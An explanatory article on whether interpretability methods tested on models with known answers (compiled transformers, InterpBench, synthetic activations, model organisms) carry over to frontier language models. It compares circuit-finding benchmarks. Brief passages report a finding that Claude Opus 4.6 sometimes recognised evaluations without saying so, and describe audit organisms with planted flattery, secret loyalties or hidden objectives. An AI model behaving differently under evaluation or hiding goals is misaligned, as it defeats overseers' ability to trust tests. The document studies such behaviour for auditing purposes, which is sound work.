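# Whether interpretability results on ground-truth testbeds transfer to frontier models

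## What a ground-truth testbed is and what transfer means

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Its methods produce claims such as "these three components copy the name" or "this direction stands for French text". For a large language model, nobody has a known right answer to check such claims against. Researchers therefore often try their methods first on a ground-truth testbed, which is a model or dataset where they know the right answer because they built it in. Researchers disagree about whether success on a testbed predicts success on frontier models, the most capable current language models, and much of the disagreement is about what "success" and "predicts" mean.

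### Inside a transformer

Current language models are, with few exceptions, transformers. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At each token position it maintains a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

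h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the residual stream, a the output of the layer's attention heads and f the output of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP. Each layer adds to the stream. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score (a logit) per vocabulary token.

Attention heads move information between positions. In a sentence that starts "The keys on the table", for example, a head can carry the information that "keys" is plural to a later position, where it helps determine whether "is" or "are" should follow. MLP neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, passes it through a simple non-linear function and adds the result back along a fixed direction. A model's activations are the values that all these parts produce on a given input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much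 interpretability work, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", from which a model may derive the features "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Many researchers assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. The more strongly a model represents "animal", the further its activation vector extends in the "animal" direction. Parts of the hypothesis hold up well in practice, though some models have features that do not fit it.

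If every feature needed its own dimension, a 768-dimensional stream could hold only 768 features. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The overlap causes interference. In this example, a reading along one direction also picks up minus one half of whatever lies along each of the others. When most features are absent from most inputs, interference is rare enough for the extra capacity to outweigh it. Because of superposition, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpreting a model neuron by neuron unreliable.

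A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. The best-known example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The correct next word is "Mary". One can get it by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one left over. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

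### Ways of testing what a part does

The crudest test is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's output to see what changes. Setting the output to zero is easy, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing, so they switched to mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This preserved the grammar but removed the information about which name had occurred twice. Mean ablation can also mislead. If a component's activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, a value the component never produces.

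An interchange intervention avoids this by using a real activation from another input. For example, a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris", and the same prompt about Italy with "Rome". The intervention repeats the France run but replaces one component's activation with the one it had in the Italy run. If the output changes to "Rome", that component carries information about the country. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses the notation IntInv(M, base, source, V) for the output of model M on the input base when the variable V takes the value it would have had on the input source. The test is sensitive only to what differs between the two prompts, so it misses components that encode "the answer is a city", which do the same thing in both runs.

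Researchers use two more tools to look for features. One is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property from activations. For example, a probe can learn to distinguish French passages from English ones using labeled activations from both. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the language, but the model may not use that information.

A probe also needs someone to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions out of a large stock:

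f = σ(E(x − b) + c), x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that makes most entries of f zero. The columns of D are the candidate feature directions, and f records how strongly each one is active. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS, the reconstruction error plus a penalty S on using many directions at once. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of f. Researchers hope that each column of D will represent a single concept, such as French text, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

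### Why researchers build models with known answers

Engineers design the training process for a language model, and that process finds weights that predict text well. The engineers don't write the algorithm that the weights implement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses how unfamiliar this algorithm can be. A small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) used Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only after analyzing the network's internals.

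So researchers have to test a proposed explanation indirectly, and those tests also need validating. The usual criterion for a circuit is faithfulness, measured by ablating everything outside the circuit and seeing whether the model still performs the task. Wang and colleagues added completeness (the circuit includes every component that contributes to the task) and minimality (it includes no unnecessary components). Their own circuit did better than a naive alternative on these criteria but still failed the hardest tests, which could mean that the circuit was wrong or that the tests were too strict. Gupta and colleagues make the general point that validating a test requires seeing whether it separates true circuits from false ones, and nobody has a known true circuit for the models that matter.

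Features have the same problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that without knowing a language model's true features, researchers may be unable to find out why an SAE scores badly. A plausible interpretation is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of BERT, an earlier Google language model, in which human annotators assigned very different meanings to the same directions depending on which dataset the example sentences came from.

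Current commercial models present the same difficulty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that turns activations into English descriptions and applied it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognized that it was being evaluated without saying so in its output. No ground truth exists to confirm this, so the researchers could only check that such descriptions were more frequent on inputs that looked like tests than on realistic ones. For a stronger test of the method, they used a deliberately misaligned model from earlier work, for which the right answer was known.

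### Four kinds of testbed

Compiled and constrained transformers provide the most complete ground truth. For a compiled transformer, a researcher writes a short program, and a tool such as Tracr translates it into weights without any training. A constrained transformer is trained with a penalty that forces its components to follow a circuit chosen in advance. Gupta and colleagues made the 86 models of InterpBench this way. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 84 such circuits, with 163 notes on what individual components do.

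In small networks trained on one algorithm, such as the modular addition transformer, researchers choose the task but training determines the mechanism. This makes the networks more natural but their ground truth weaker. The task's mathematics is exact, but the "known answer" about the mechanism comes from earlier reverse engineering and is only as reliable as that work.

With synthetic activations there is no language model at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose a set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, decide at random which of them are active in a given sample and how strongly, and add them up:

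x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

An SAE receives only the sums x, and the researchers then compare the directions it learned with the ones they put in. Their standard version packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, about 21 per dimension. The linear representation hypothesis holds by construction in this testbed, but it is uncertain whether it holds in real models.

The last kind is the model organism, a language model that researchers fine-tune (train further) to have a particular behaviour, fact or goal. The 56 models in AuditBench, for instance, have planted traits such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Sharkey and colleagues instead use the phrase for a few networks that the whole field would study in depth, as biologists study fruit flies, but the first sense has since become common. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to train your model organism* that such tests assume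 the organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for findings about a method to generalise.

Researchers know much less about a model organism than about a compiled transformer. If they trained a model to flatter, they know that it flatters but not which heads or neurons produce the flattery. A model organism can therefore show whether an investigator using a tool identifies the right behaviour, but not whether the tool describes the mechanism correctly. Across the four kinds of testbed, those with more complete ground truth tend to resemble deployed language models less.

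### Three things that can transfer

One kind of transfer, finding transfer, occurs when a mechanism uncovered on a testbed also appears in large trained models. This is close to what Rai and colleagues discuss as universality. They note that if mechanisms recur across models, work on toy models can teach us about state-of-the-art ones; otherwise, each model and task needs its own investigation. Recurrence can be partial. For example, induction heads continue repeated sequences: after "Mr Dursley" has appeared once, a later "Mr D" leads to "ursley". Researchers first described these heads in a toy language model. Wang and colleagues later found them in GPT-2 small, where they unexpectedly helped detect a repeated name.

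The other two senses concern methods. Ranking transfer means that the method that does best on the testbed also does best on large trained models. Score transfer means that a method's success rate is about the same in both places. An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Two methods look for hidden behaviours, and the figures are the share they find:

| | Testbed | Large language model |
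|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95% | 45% |
| Method B | 80% | 30% |

The ranking transfers, but the scores do not. The testbed is therefore reliable for choosing between A and B, but not for judging how likely a behaviour is to be absent when a search finds nothing. Method A misses one behaviour in twenty on the testbed and more than half on the large model. Scores can also roughly transfer when the ranking does not. If A and B scored 81% and 79% on the testbed and 78% and 80% on the large model, each score would have moved by three points or less, but the ranking would have flipped.

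Two rankings are also more likely to agree by chance when they include few methods. Random rankings of two methods match half the time, while random rankings of five match completely only once in 120 times on average.

The right-hand column of such a table is the hard one to fill, because score transfer requires the same measurement on both sides, so someone must know the answer for the large model too. Where nobody does, researchers use a substitute measure, and then only rankings can be compared. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score SAEs on synthetic data by how well they recover the true features, then compare the resulting ranking with results from language models, where the benchmarks measure other things.

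### How large the models with known answers are

Model organisms come closest to filling that column. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built its main set of organisms on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Anthropic used the same base model for an open replication of its organism with a hidden objective. Researchers have also fine-tuned larger open models into organisms, some with several hundred billion parameters. Many testbeds are far smaller. For example, the InterpBench transformer for indirect object identification has six layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers.

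In the open literature, claims about how an interpretability method will perform on a frontier model usually extrapolate from models of 70 billion parameters or less, and often from far smaller ones. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Anzen Research, forty times as many as Llama 3.3 70B. It reasonably represents the frontier of mid-2026, since the deeplearning.ai article *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* puts its performance within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The difference in computation is less than fortyfold, because Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Anthropic has also planted misbehaviour in its own models, but it does not publish their sizes.

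## Compiled transformers and the attempt to give them natural weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs into transformers. Because researchers write the program, they know what every attention head and MLP in the resulting model does. But the weights look nothing like those of a trained model, and much of the later work on such testbeds has tried to make the weights more natural while still knowing which algorithm the model implements.

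### From a program to weights

Tracr's programs are written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 around the operations a transformer can perform. A RASP variable holds one value for each token position. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values at that position, as an MLP does. A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as an attention head does. For each position, "select" marks which positions to read from, and "aggregate" averages a variable over those positions.

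Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line gives 1 where the token is x and 0 elsewhere. The second marks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the zeros and ones over the marked positions, which yields the fraction. On the input "x a c x" the two variables take these values:

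| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr first represents the program as a graph and lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are finite. It then turns each operation into a block from a library of hand-built parts. In the example program, the first line becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table from tokens to 0 or 1, and the other two lines become one attention head. Tracr multiplies the head's attention scores by 100, so that the marked positions get almost equal weight and the rest get almost none. At the third position of the example, the head puts about a third of its attention on each of "x", "a" and "c", and writes 1/3. Finally, Tracr assigns the blocks to layers and assembles the weight matrices. Its models always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting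 with attention, so this program becomes a four-layer model whose first and last layers do nothing.

The residual stream of this model has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (the token, its position and a constant), one holds is_x and one holds frac_prevs. Each variable has its own directions, at right angles to all the others, and keeps them through the whole network even if only one layer uses them. A reading of is_x therefore picks up nothing from any other variable, and a researcher can see what the model is computing by printing the stream. Lindner and colleagues list this layout as one way in which compiled models are unrealistic. Another is that RASP cannot express a computation that only makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely, which is what many circuits in language models do.

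Writing RASP by hand is slow, and a useful testbed needs many models. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write the programs for *TracrBench*, a dataset of 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. With 20 worked examples and five attempts at each task, GPT-4-turbo got 57 of 101 test programs right, although it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. For the dataset, they accepted 49 programs from an earlier GPT-4 version and wrote the other 72 themselves. They compared each compiled transformer with a Python function on 1,000 inputs. Most programs call around six RASP functions, and the largest models have 2.7 million parameters, about a millionth as many as Kimi K3.

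### What compression did to the features

Trained models pack their features more tightly, so Lindner and colleagues tried to squeeze compiled models into fewer dimensions. They froze all of Tracr's weights and trained a single matrix W, through which every layer reads from and writes to a smaller residual stream. The training minimised

L_out + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖²

where L_out compares the outputs of the original and compressed models, and hᵢ and ĥᵢ are their vectors after layer i. The second term pushes the compressed model to go through the same steps as the original, as well as to reach the same answers.

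The x-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, but got worse below 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, Lindner and colleagues found that W had discarded the directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never needs to tell apart. The token "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept separate directions, though "x" and is_x shared some of their space, presumably because they carry almost the same information. The position features, only one of which is active at a time, had moved into overlapping directions, which matches what earlier toy models had shown about superposition.

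Lindner and colleagues also compressed a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers. The program works out each number's target position, and an attention head then moves the number there. In the compiled model, the target position takes one dimension for each possible value. The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's was only about 0.8 (it would be 1 if they pointed the same way). They traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed model seemed to store as a single number along one direction. Gradient descent produced this different encoding even though it could change only W and the loss penalised every departure from the original, so the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth.

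### Training a transformer to follow a known circuit

InterpBench replaces the compiled weights with learned ones. Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer by gradient descent to reproduce the compiled one's computation step by step. Their method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), extends interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2022.

Call the compiled model H and the new transformer L. Before training, the researchers assign each step V of H to a component Π(V) of L, which leaves some components U of L with nothing to do. Training then draws two inputs, a base b and a source s, and computes three losses:

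- Outputs: Loss(L(b), y), where y is the correct output for b.
- Known program: Loss(IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)), IntInv(H, b, s, V)).
- Strictness: Loss(IntInv(L, b, s, U), y).

Suppose the base is "x a c x" and the source is "a a c a", which contains no x. Replacing is_x in the program with its value on the source makes the program return 0 everywhere. The second loss trains L to do the same when the MLP assigned to is_x receives its activations from the source. The third loss applies the same swap to a component that has no assigned step, and the output should then stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

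IIT uses only the first two losses. It never intervenes on the unassigned components, so a model can satisfy both losses even if those components contribute to its output. Gupta and colleagues trained models with and without the strictness loss and found that, without it, components outside the circuit affected the output.

Of the 86 InterpBench models, 26 follow programs that GPT-4 wrote, 59 follow TracrBench programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object identification circuit. Gupta and colleagues used up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually needs one or two, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They trained the 16 main models until swapping assigned components always gave the program's answer and swapping unassigned ones never changed the answer. Most models took one to eight hours on one GPU. Larger circuits can require more compute.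 For *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained their own indirect object identification model in the same way. It took 70 hours on an H100, a much faster GPU, although its residual stream had only 64 dimensions.

The method also fails on many programs. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied it to 30 more programs from TracrBench in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program on new inputs, which left eight. InterpBench is therefore probably weighted towards circuits that transformers can easily be trained to follow by gradient descent.

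The 86 circuits are also small, and many are alike. Khan and colleagues counted an average of 1.94 components per circuit in the 84 that come from programs, and ten in the largest, while the circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. Many InterpBench programs only do arithmetic on each number separately, such as squaring it or adding one. Tan and colleagues set aside 48 of the 84 models because they had the same circuits as eight others, and one more because the released model was defective, which left 35.

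### How well the known circuit survived

Gupta and colleagues tested the 16 main models by swapping one component at a time for its value on another input. In 11 of them, swapping any component in the circuit changed the answer every time. Swapping components outside the circuit rarely had any effect, and the most influential of them changed 9% of answers. Mean ablation gave the same maximum.

Zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, gave less clear results. In a model that computes the difference between the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the answers when zeroed. This can happen because the strictness loss penalises a component only if the output changes when the component takes its value from another input. A component that always adds the same constant is therefore not penalised, but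 zeroing it removes the constant. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable.

They then removed everything outside the circuit at once, using mean ablation. The models that output categories kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, while the bracket model fell to 53% and the x-counting model to zero. The test counted a numerical answer as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. With a tolerance of 0.25, the x-counting model reached 84%, but that tolerance is very loose for a fraction between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that removing many components together can put any model into a state it never normally enters.

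The training may also have contributed. The original strictness loss swapped one unassigned component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suspected that two unassigned heads could therefore both do a job that belongs to the circuit, because whenever the training swapped one, the other would still do it. They changed the loss to swap each unassigned component with a probability of 50%, so that all of them are sometimes swapped at once. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added later.

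Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, put ten of those later models through a harder test. They replaced the signals from outside the known circuit with activations from other prompts, and the circuits still gave the full model's answer between 97.33% and 100% of the time. This looks much better than the results for the 16 main models, although all ten of the later models output categories, and the replacement signals were real activations instead of averages.

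Geng and colleagues had to adapt the circuits before they could run this test. InterpBench trains its models at the level of whole heads and MLPs, and they found that keeping only the listed connections between these components could leave out contributions that the circuit needs. The ground truth is therefore more reliable about which components belong to a circuit than about how they connect. The choice of ablation again mattered. With zero ablation, the usual faithfulness score for one model was higher for an altered circuit of the same size than for the known circuit in 72% of comparisons.

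### Several circuits in one MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso made their change to the loss while training transformers in which several known circuits run through the same MLP. They trained such models because an InterpBench model runs only one algorithm and has too few features to need superposition, while a language model uses the same neurons for many tasks.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed four tasks by hand: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, deleting consecutive duplicates, and deleting any token that has appeared before. A token at the start of the input identifies the task, and one attention head reads it. The circuits share MLPs but not attention heads. A letter from one task has no meaning in a task about brackets, so for interchange interventions between tasks, they replaced such tokens with random ones from the right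 vocabulary.

The researchers hoped that neurons in the shared MLPs would become polysemantic, meaning that single neurons would respond to unrelated things, but they ran out of time before testing this. They had also planned to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the models. If an SAE did not find the expected features, the SAE might be at fault, or SIIT might not have put those features where the researchers intended, and they could not tell which without an independent check on the model.

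Their review of the InterpBench models that were public at the time gives some reason for this worry. They found that some models did not work as intended and that others had memorised their answers. The five they named as the most robust included the x-counting and bracket models, the two that lost the most accuracy when Gupta and colleagues removed everything outside the circuit.

### How natural the trained models are

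Gupta and colleagues describe their models as realistic based on two comparisons with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. In the first, they used KL divergence to compare the distribution of values in one MLP weight matrix from the x-counting model with that of an ordinary model. KL divergence is zero when two distributions match.

In the second comparison, of behaviour, they ran ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by removing connections one by one and keeping those that matter to the output. They mean-ablated everything ACDC rejected, at a range of thresholds, and checked whether their models' accuracy rose and fell with that of ordinary models.

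| | Tracr | IIT | SIIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight distribution: distance from ordinary model | 6.87 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy under ablation: correlation with ordinary model | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Outside components affect the output | No | Yes | Very little |

On both measures, SIIT models are much closer to ordinary ones than Tracr models are. The evidence is narrow, since the first row covers one matrix in one task and the second averages over five tasks. A histogram of weights also doesn't record where each weight sits, so shuffling the numbers in a matrix would destroy the computation but leave the histogram unchanged. The match shows that the weights have realistic sizes, but not that ordinary training would arrive at the same algorithm or divide it among the heads in the same way.

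There are signs that it would not. When Gupta and colleagues left out the strictness loss, the trained models used spare components in the computation. These IIT models were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures, though the researchers consider the gap too small to support a conclusion. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model had also moved to a different encoding. In both cases, gradient descent departed from the compiled design where the constraints allowed it.

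By design, the strictness loss also rules out the redundant components that trained language models often have. Gupta and colleagues' measurements on indirect object identification show how much this could matter. In GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the published circuit changed the answer in a median of 1.4% of cases, compared with 0.8% for components outside the circuit (excluding the first MLP, which the original analysis had not covered). In the InterpBench version, the median for circuit components was 99%. Some of this gap probably comes from the mapping, since InterpBench assigns each step to an entire layer, while GPT-2 small spreads a step over several heads. Even so, a method that looks for components with large individual effects can find them easily in InterpBench but has very little signal in GPT-2 small.

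The training may also make InterpBench unnaturally hard for methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them to score 100% on the intervention tests. The simplest of these methods did poorly on InterpBench, but that may be due more to how the models were trained than to any weakness that would matter in a language model.

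Researchers disagree about what a failure on these testbeds means. Thurnherr and Scheurer expect any method that can interpret trained transformers to work on compiled ones too. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that methods which cannot find accurate circuits in InterpBench will not find faithful ones in state-of-the-art language models. Lindner and colleagues also treat compiled models as a minimum bar, but they add that a method might depend on properties that only real models have. The small gradients are a plausible example of such a difference, and they make failure on InterpBench weaker evidence that a method will fail elsewhere.

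Testing the same tool on both kinds of model would help to settle this, and Khan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with their AI agents. On InterpBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of components averaged 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.4's averaged 0.46. On ten components of an arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model, Claude got eight right, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on both models, and both agents did better on Llama. The matching order is weak evidence because there were only two agents, and they may have remembered the published analysis of the Llama circuit.

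## Circuit-finding methods ranked on known circuits and on language models

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for indirect object identification by hand. Researchers have since automated the search and run several of the resulting algorithms on both InterpBench's known circuits and language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Circuit finding is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can directly check whether methods rank the same way on known circuits and on language models.

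### How the methods choose edges

The algorithms treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later component that reads its output. Each head has three inputs. The query and key determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if these inputs are counted separately. Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can use edge patching to replace one term of that sum, for that component only, with its value on another prompt.

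ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, patches edges one by one, working backwards from the output. If patching an edge changes the output by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays patched. Otherwise ACDC restores it. The edges left unpatched at the end form the circuit. ACDC has to run the model once for every edge, so it is slow on large models.

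Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate from gradients. For an edge from u to v, it computes

effect ≈ (a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v

where a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original and the other prompt, a_v is v's input, and m measures the model's preference for the right answer. A few passes through the model give estimates for all edges at once.

The estimate is wrong when the slope at the original prompt differs from the average slope between the two activation values. Suppose m rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the other, swapping it lowers m by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two values. The true average here is 1/3, and multiplying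 it by the change of 3 gives the correct drop of 1. EAP-IG has a version that moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to the other (EAP-IG-inputs) and a slower one that does the same to the activations at each layer (EAP-IG-activations).

Mask methods give every edge (or node) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its original signal gets through. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together, setting as many as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. Subnetwork Probing (SP) and Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS) work this way. Unlike EAP, they account for how removing one edge changes the importance of another.

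### Scores on InterpBench and Tracr

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. AUROC is 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing.

ACDC did best overall, but EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, and SP with edge masks came close behind. SP with node masks was clearly worse, and plain EAP was last. Across the 16 models, a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn EAP score about 91% of the time, but higher than a score from SP with edge masks only 54% of the time. EAP's poor result is consistent with the very small gradients of these models, and EAP-IG seems to have solved most of that problem by averaging gradients along a path. The order varied by task. On a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even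 number of letters, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

The methods that InterpBench ranks perform about equally well on compiled Tracr models, probably because Tracr's circuits are too easy to find. Earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues, which included two Tracr models, found node-mask SP about as good as ACDC. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the Tracr tests with edge versions of SP and of a gradient method similar to EAP. Both of these methods and ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly. When Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on both Tracr and InterpBench models, its edge score was at least as high on the Tracr version in all but five cases.

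### How ablation changes the right answer

The perfect scores on Tracr depended on a correction to the ground-truth circuits. One of the two models was the x-counting program, in which an attention head needs each token's position to average over the earlier tokens. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge that carries this information as part of the circuit. Setting the edge to zero breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. All three methods search by swapping or by approximating a swap, so they left the edge out, which counted as a mistake under the original ground truth. Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the ground truth, and the mistakes disappeared.

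Both keys are correct, but one lists everything the program needs, and the other lists only what it needs to respond to differences between prompts. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires choosing an ablation as well as a set of prompts.

The choice matters just as much in language models. Wang and colleagues reported that their GPT-2 circuit recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they replaced activations with averages or with activations from another prompt, and whether they distinguished token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Scores also varied widely between individual prompts, so a good average could hide many failures.

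A circuit for recalling athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, shows how this happens. Replacing all of the model's activations with their averages leaves accuracy at about 33%, which is chance for three possible sports. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because those activations carry evidence for a wrong answer. A circuit has to overcome that evidence only in the second test.

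### The same methods on trained models

*MIB* tests circuit-finding methods on its own InterpBench-style model and on four trained language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. It does not include ACDC; the closest method it tests is exact edge patching, which also patches every edge but restores each one before patching the next.

On the InterpBench model, the score is again the AUROC. Nobody knows the true edges of the other four, so *MIB* measures faithfulness instead:

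f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the preference for the right answer, N the full model, C the circuit and ∅ the model with every edge ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full model has f = 1. *MIB* calculates f for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and reports the area between the resulting curve and 1, called the circuit-model distance (CMD). A lower CMD is better.

The table gives the AUROC on the InterpBench model and the CMD on three of the language models. The first four columns of figures cover indirect object identification, and the last covers ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. Ranks are in brackets where all ten methods ran.

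| Method | InterpBench AUROC | GPT-2 CMD | Qwen 0.5B CMD | Llama 8B CMD | Llama 8B CMD, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 (1) | 0.03 (2=) | 0.01 (1) | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 (2) | 0.29 (7) | 0.18 (6) | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| EAP, learned ablation values | 0.77 (3) | 0.30 (8) | 0.16 (5) | – | – |
| UGS masks | 0.74 (4) | 0.03 (2=) | 0.03 (3) | – | – |
| EAP, swapped activations | 0.73 (5) | 0.03 (2=) | 0.15 (4) | 0.01 | 0.18 |
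| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 (6=) | 0.03 (2=) | 0.02 (2) | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 (6=) | 0.42 (10) | 0.69 (10) | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.62 (8) | 0.27 (6) | 0.20 (7) | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Node attribution | 0.30 (9) | 0.38 (9) | 0.33 (8) | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 (10) | 0.02 (1) | 0.49 (9) | – | – |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

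The rank correlation between the ten methods' scores on InterpBench and on Qwen is about 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between InterpBench and GPT-2 is about zero. Between GPT-2 and Qwen it is only about 0.47, even though the task and metric are the same. These estimates are imprecise because there are only ten methods, and several are close variants. Still, InterpBench predicts Qwen's ranking at least as well as GPT-2 does on these figures.

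Across the settings, EAP-IG-activations and UGS are strong on this task and plain node attribution is weak. The top of this ranking does not hold on harder questions. On ARC Challenge with Llama 8B, EAP-IG-activations did worse than every version of EAP that was run. The model and metric were the same for both tasks, so the task must account for the change.

EAP with mean ablation falls from second on InterpBench to seventh on GPT-2, probably mostly because the metric changes. For GPT-2, *MIB* calculates CMD by swapping in activations from another prompt, which favours methods that searched in the same way. For InterpBench, it uses AUROC, which only compares a method's ranking with a list of edges, so scoring involves no ablation.

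Exact edge patching has the largest reversal, from worse than random on the InterpBench model to best on GPT-2. On Qwen it was second to last, so its failure on the known circuit did predict poor performance there. The metric cannot explain the difference between GPT-2 and Qwen. *MIB* suggests that the method may have done worse because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge in isolation.

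Information flow routes, which compares the vectors that components write and read without intervening on the model, fell from the middle of the table to the bottom. On Llama it was worse than random at indirect object identification. The method may really do worse on language models, but the metric changed along with the model, so the drop could also come from the metric. Separating the two effects would require CMD scores for the InterpBench model, for which *MIB* reports only edge recovery.

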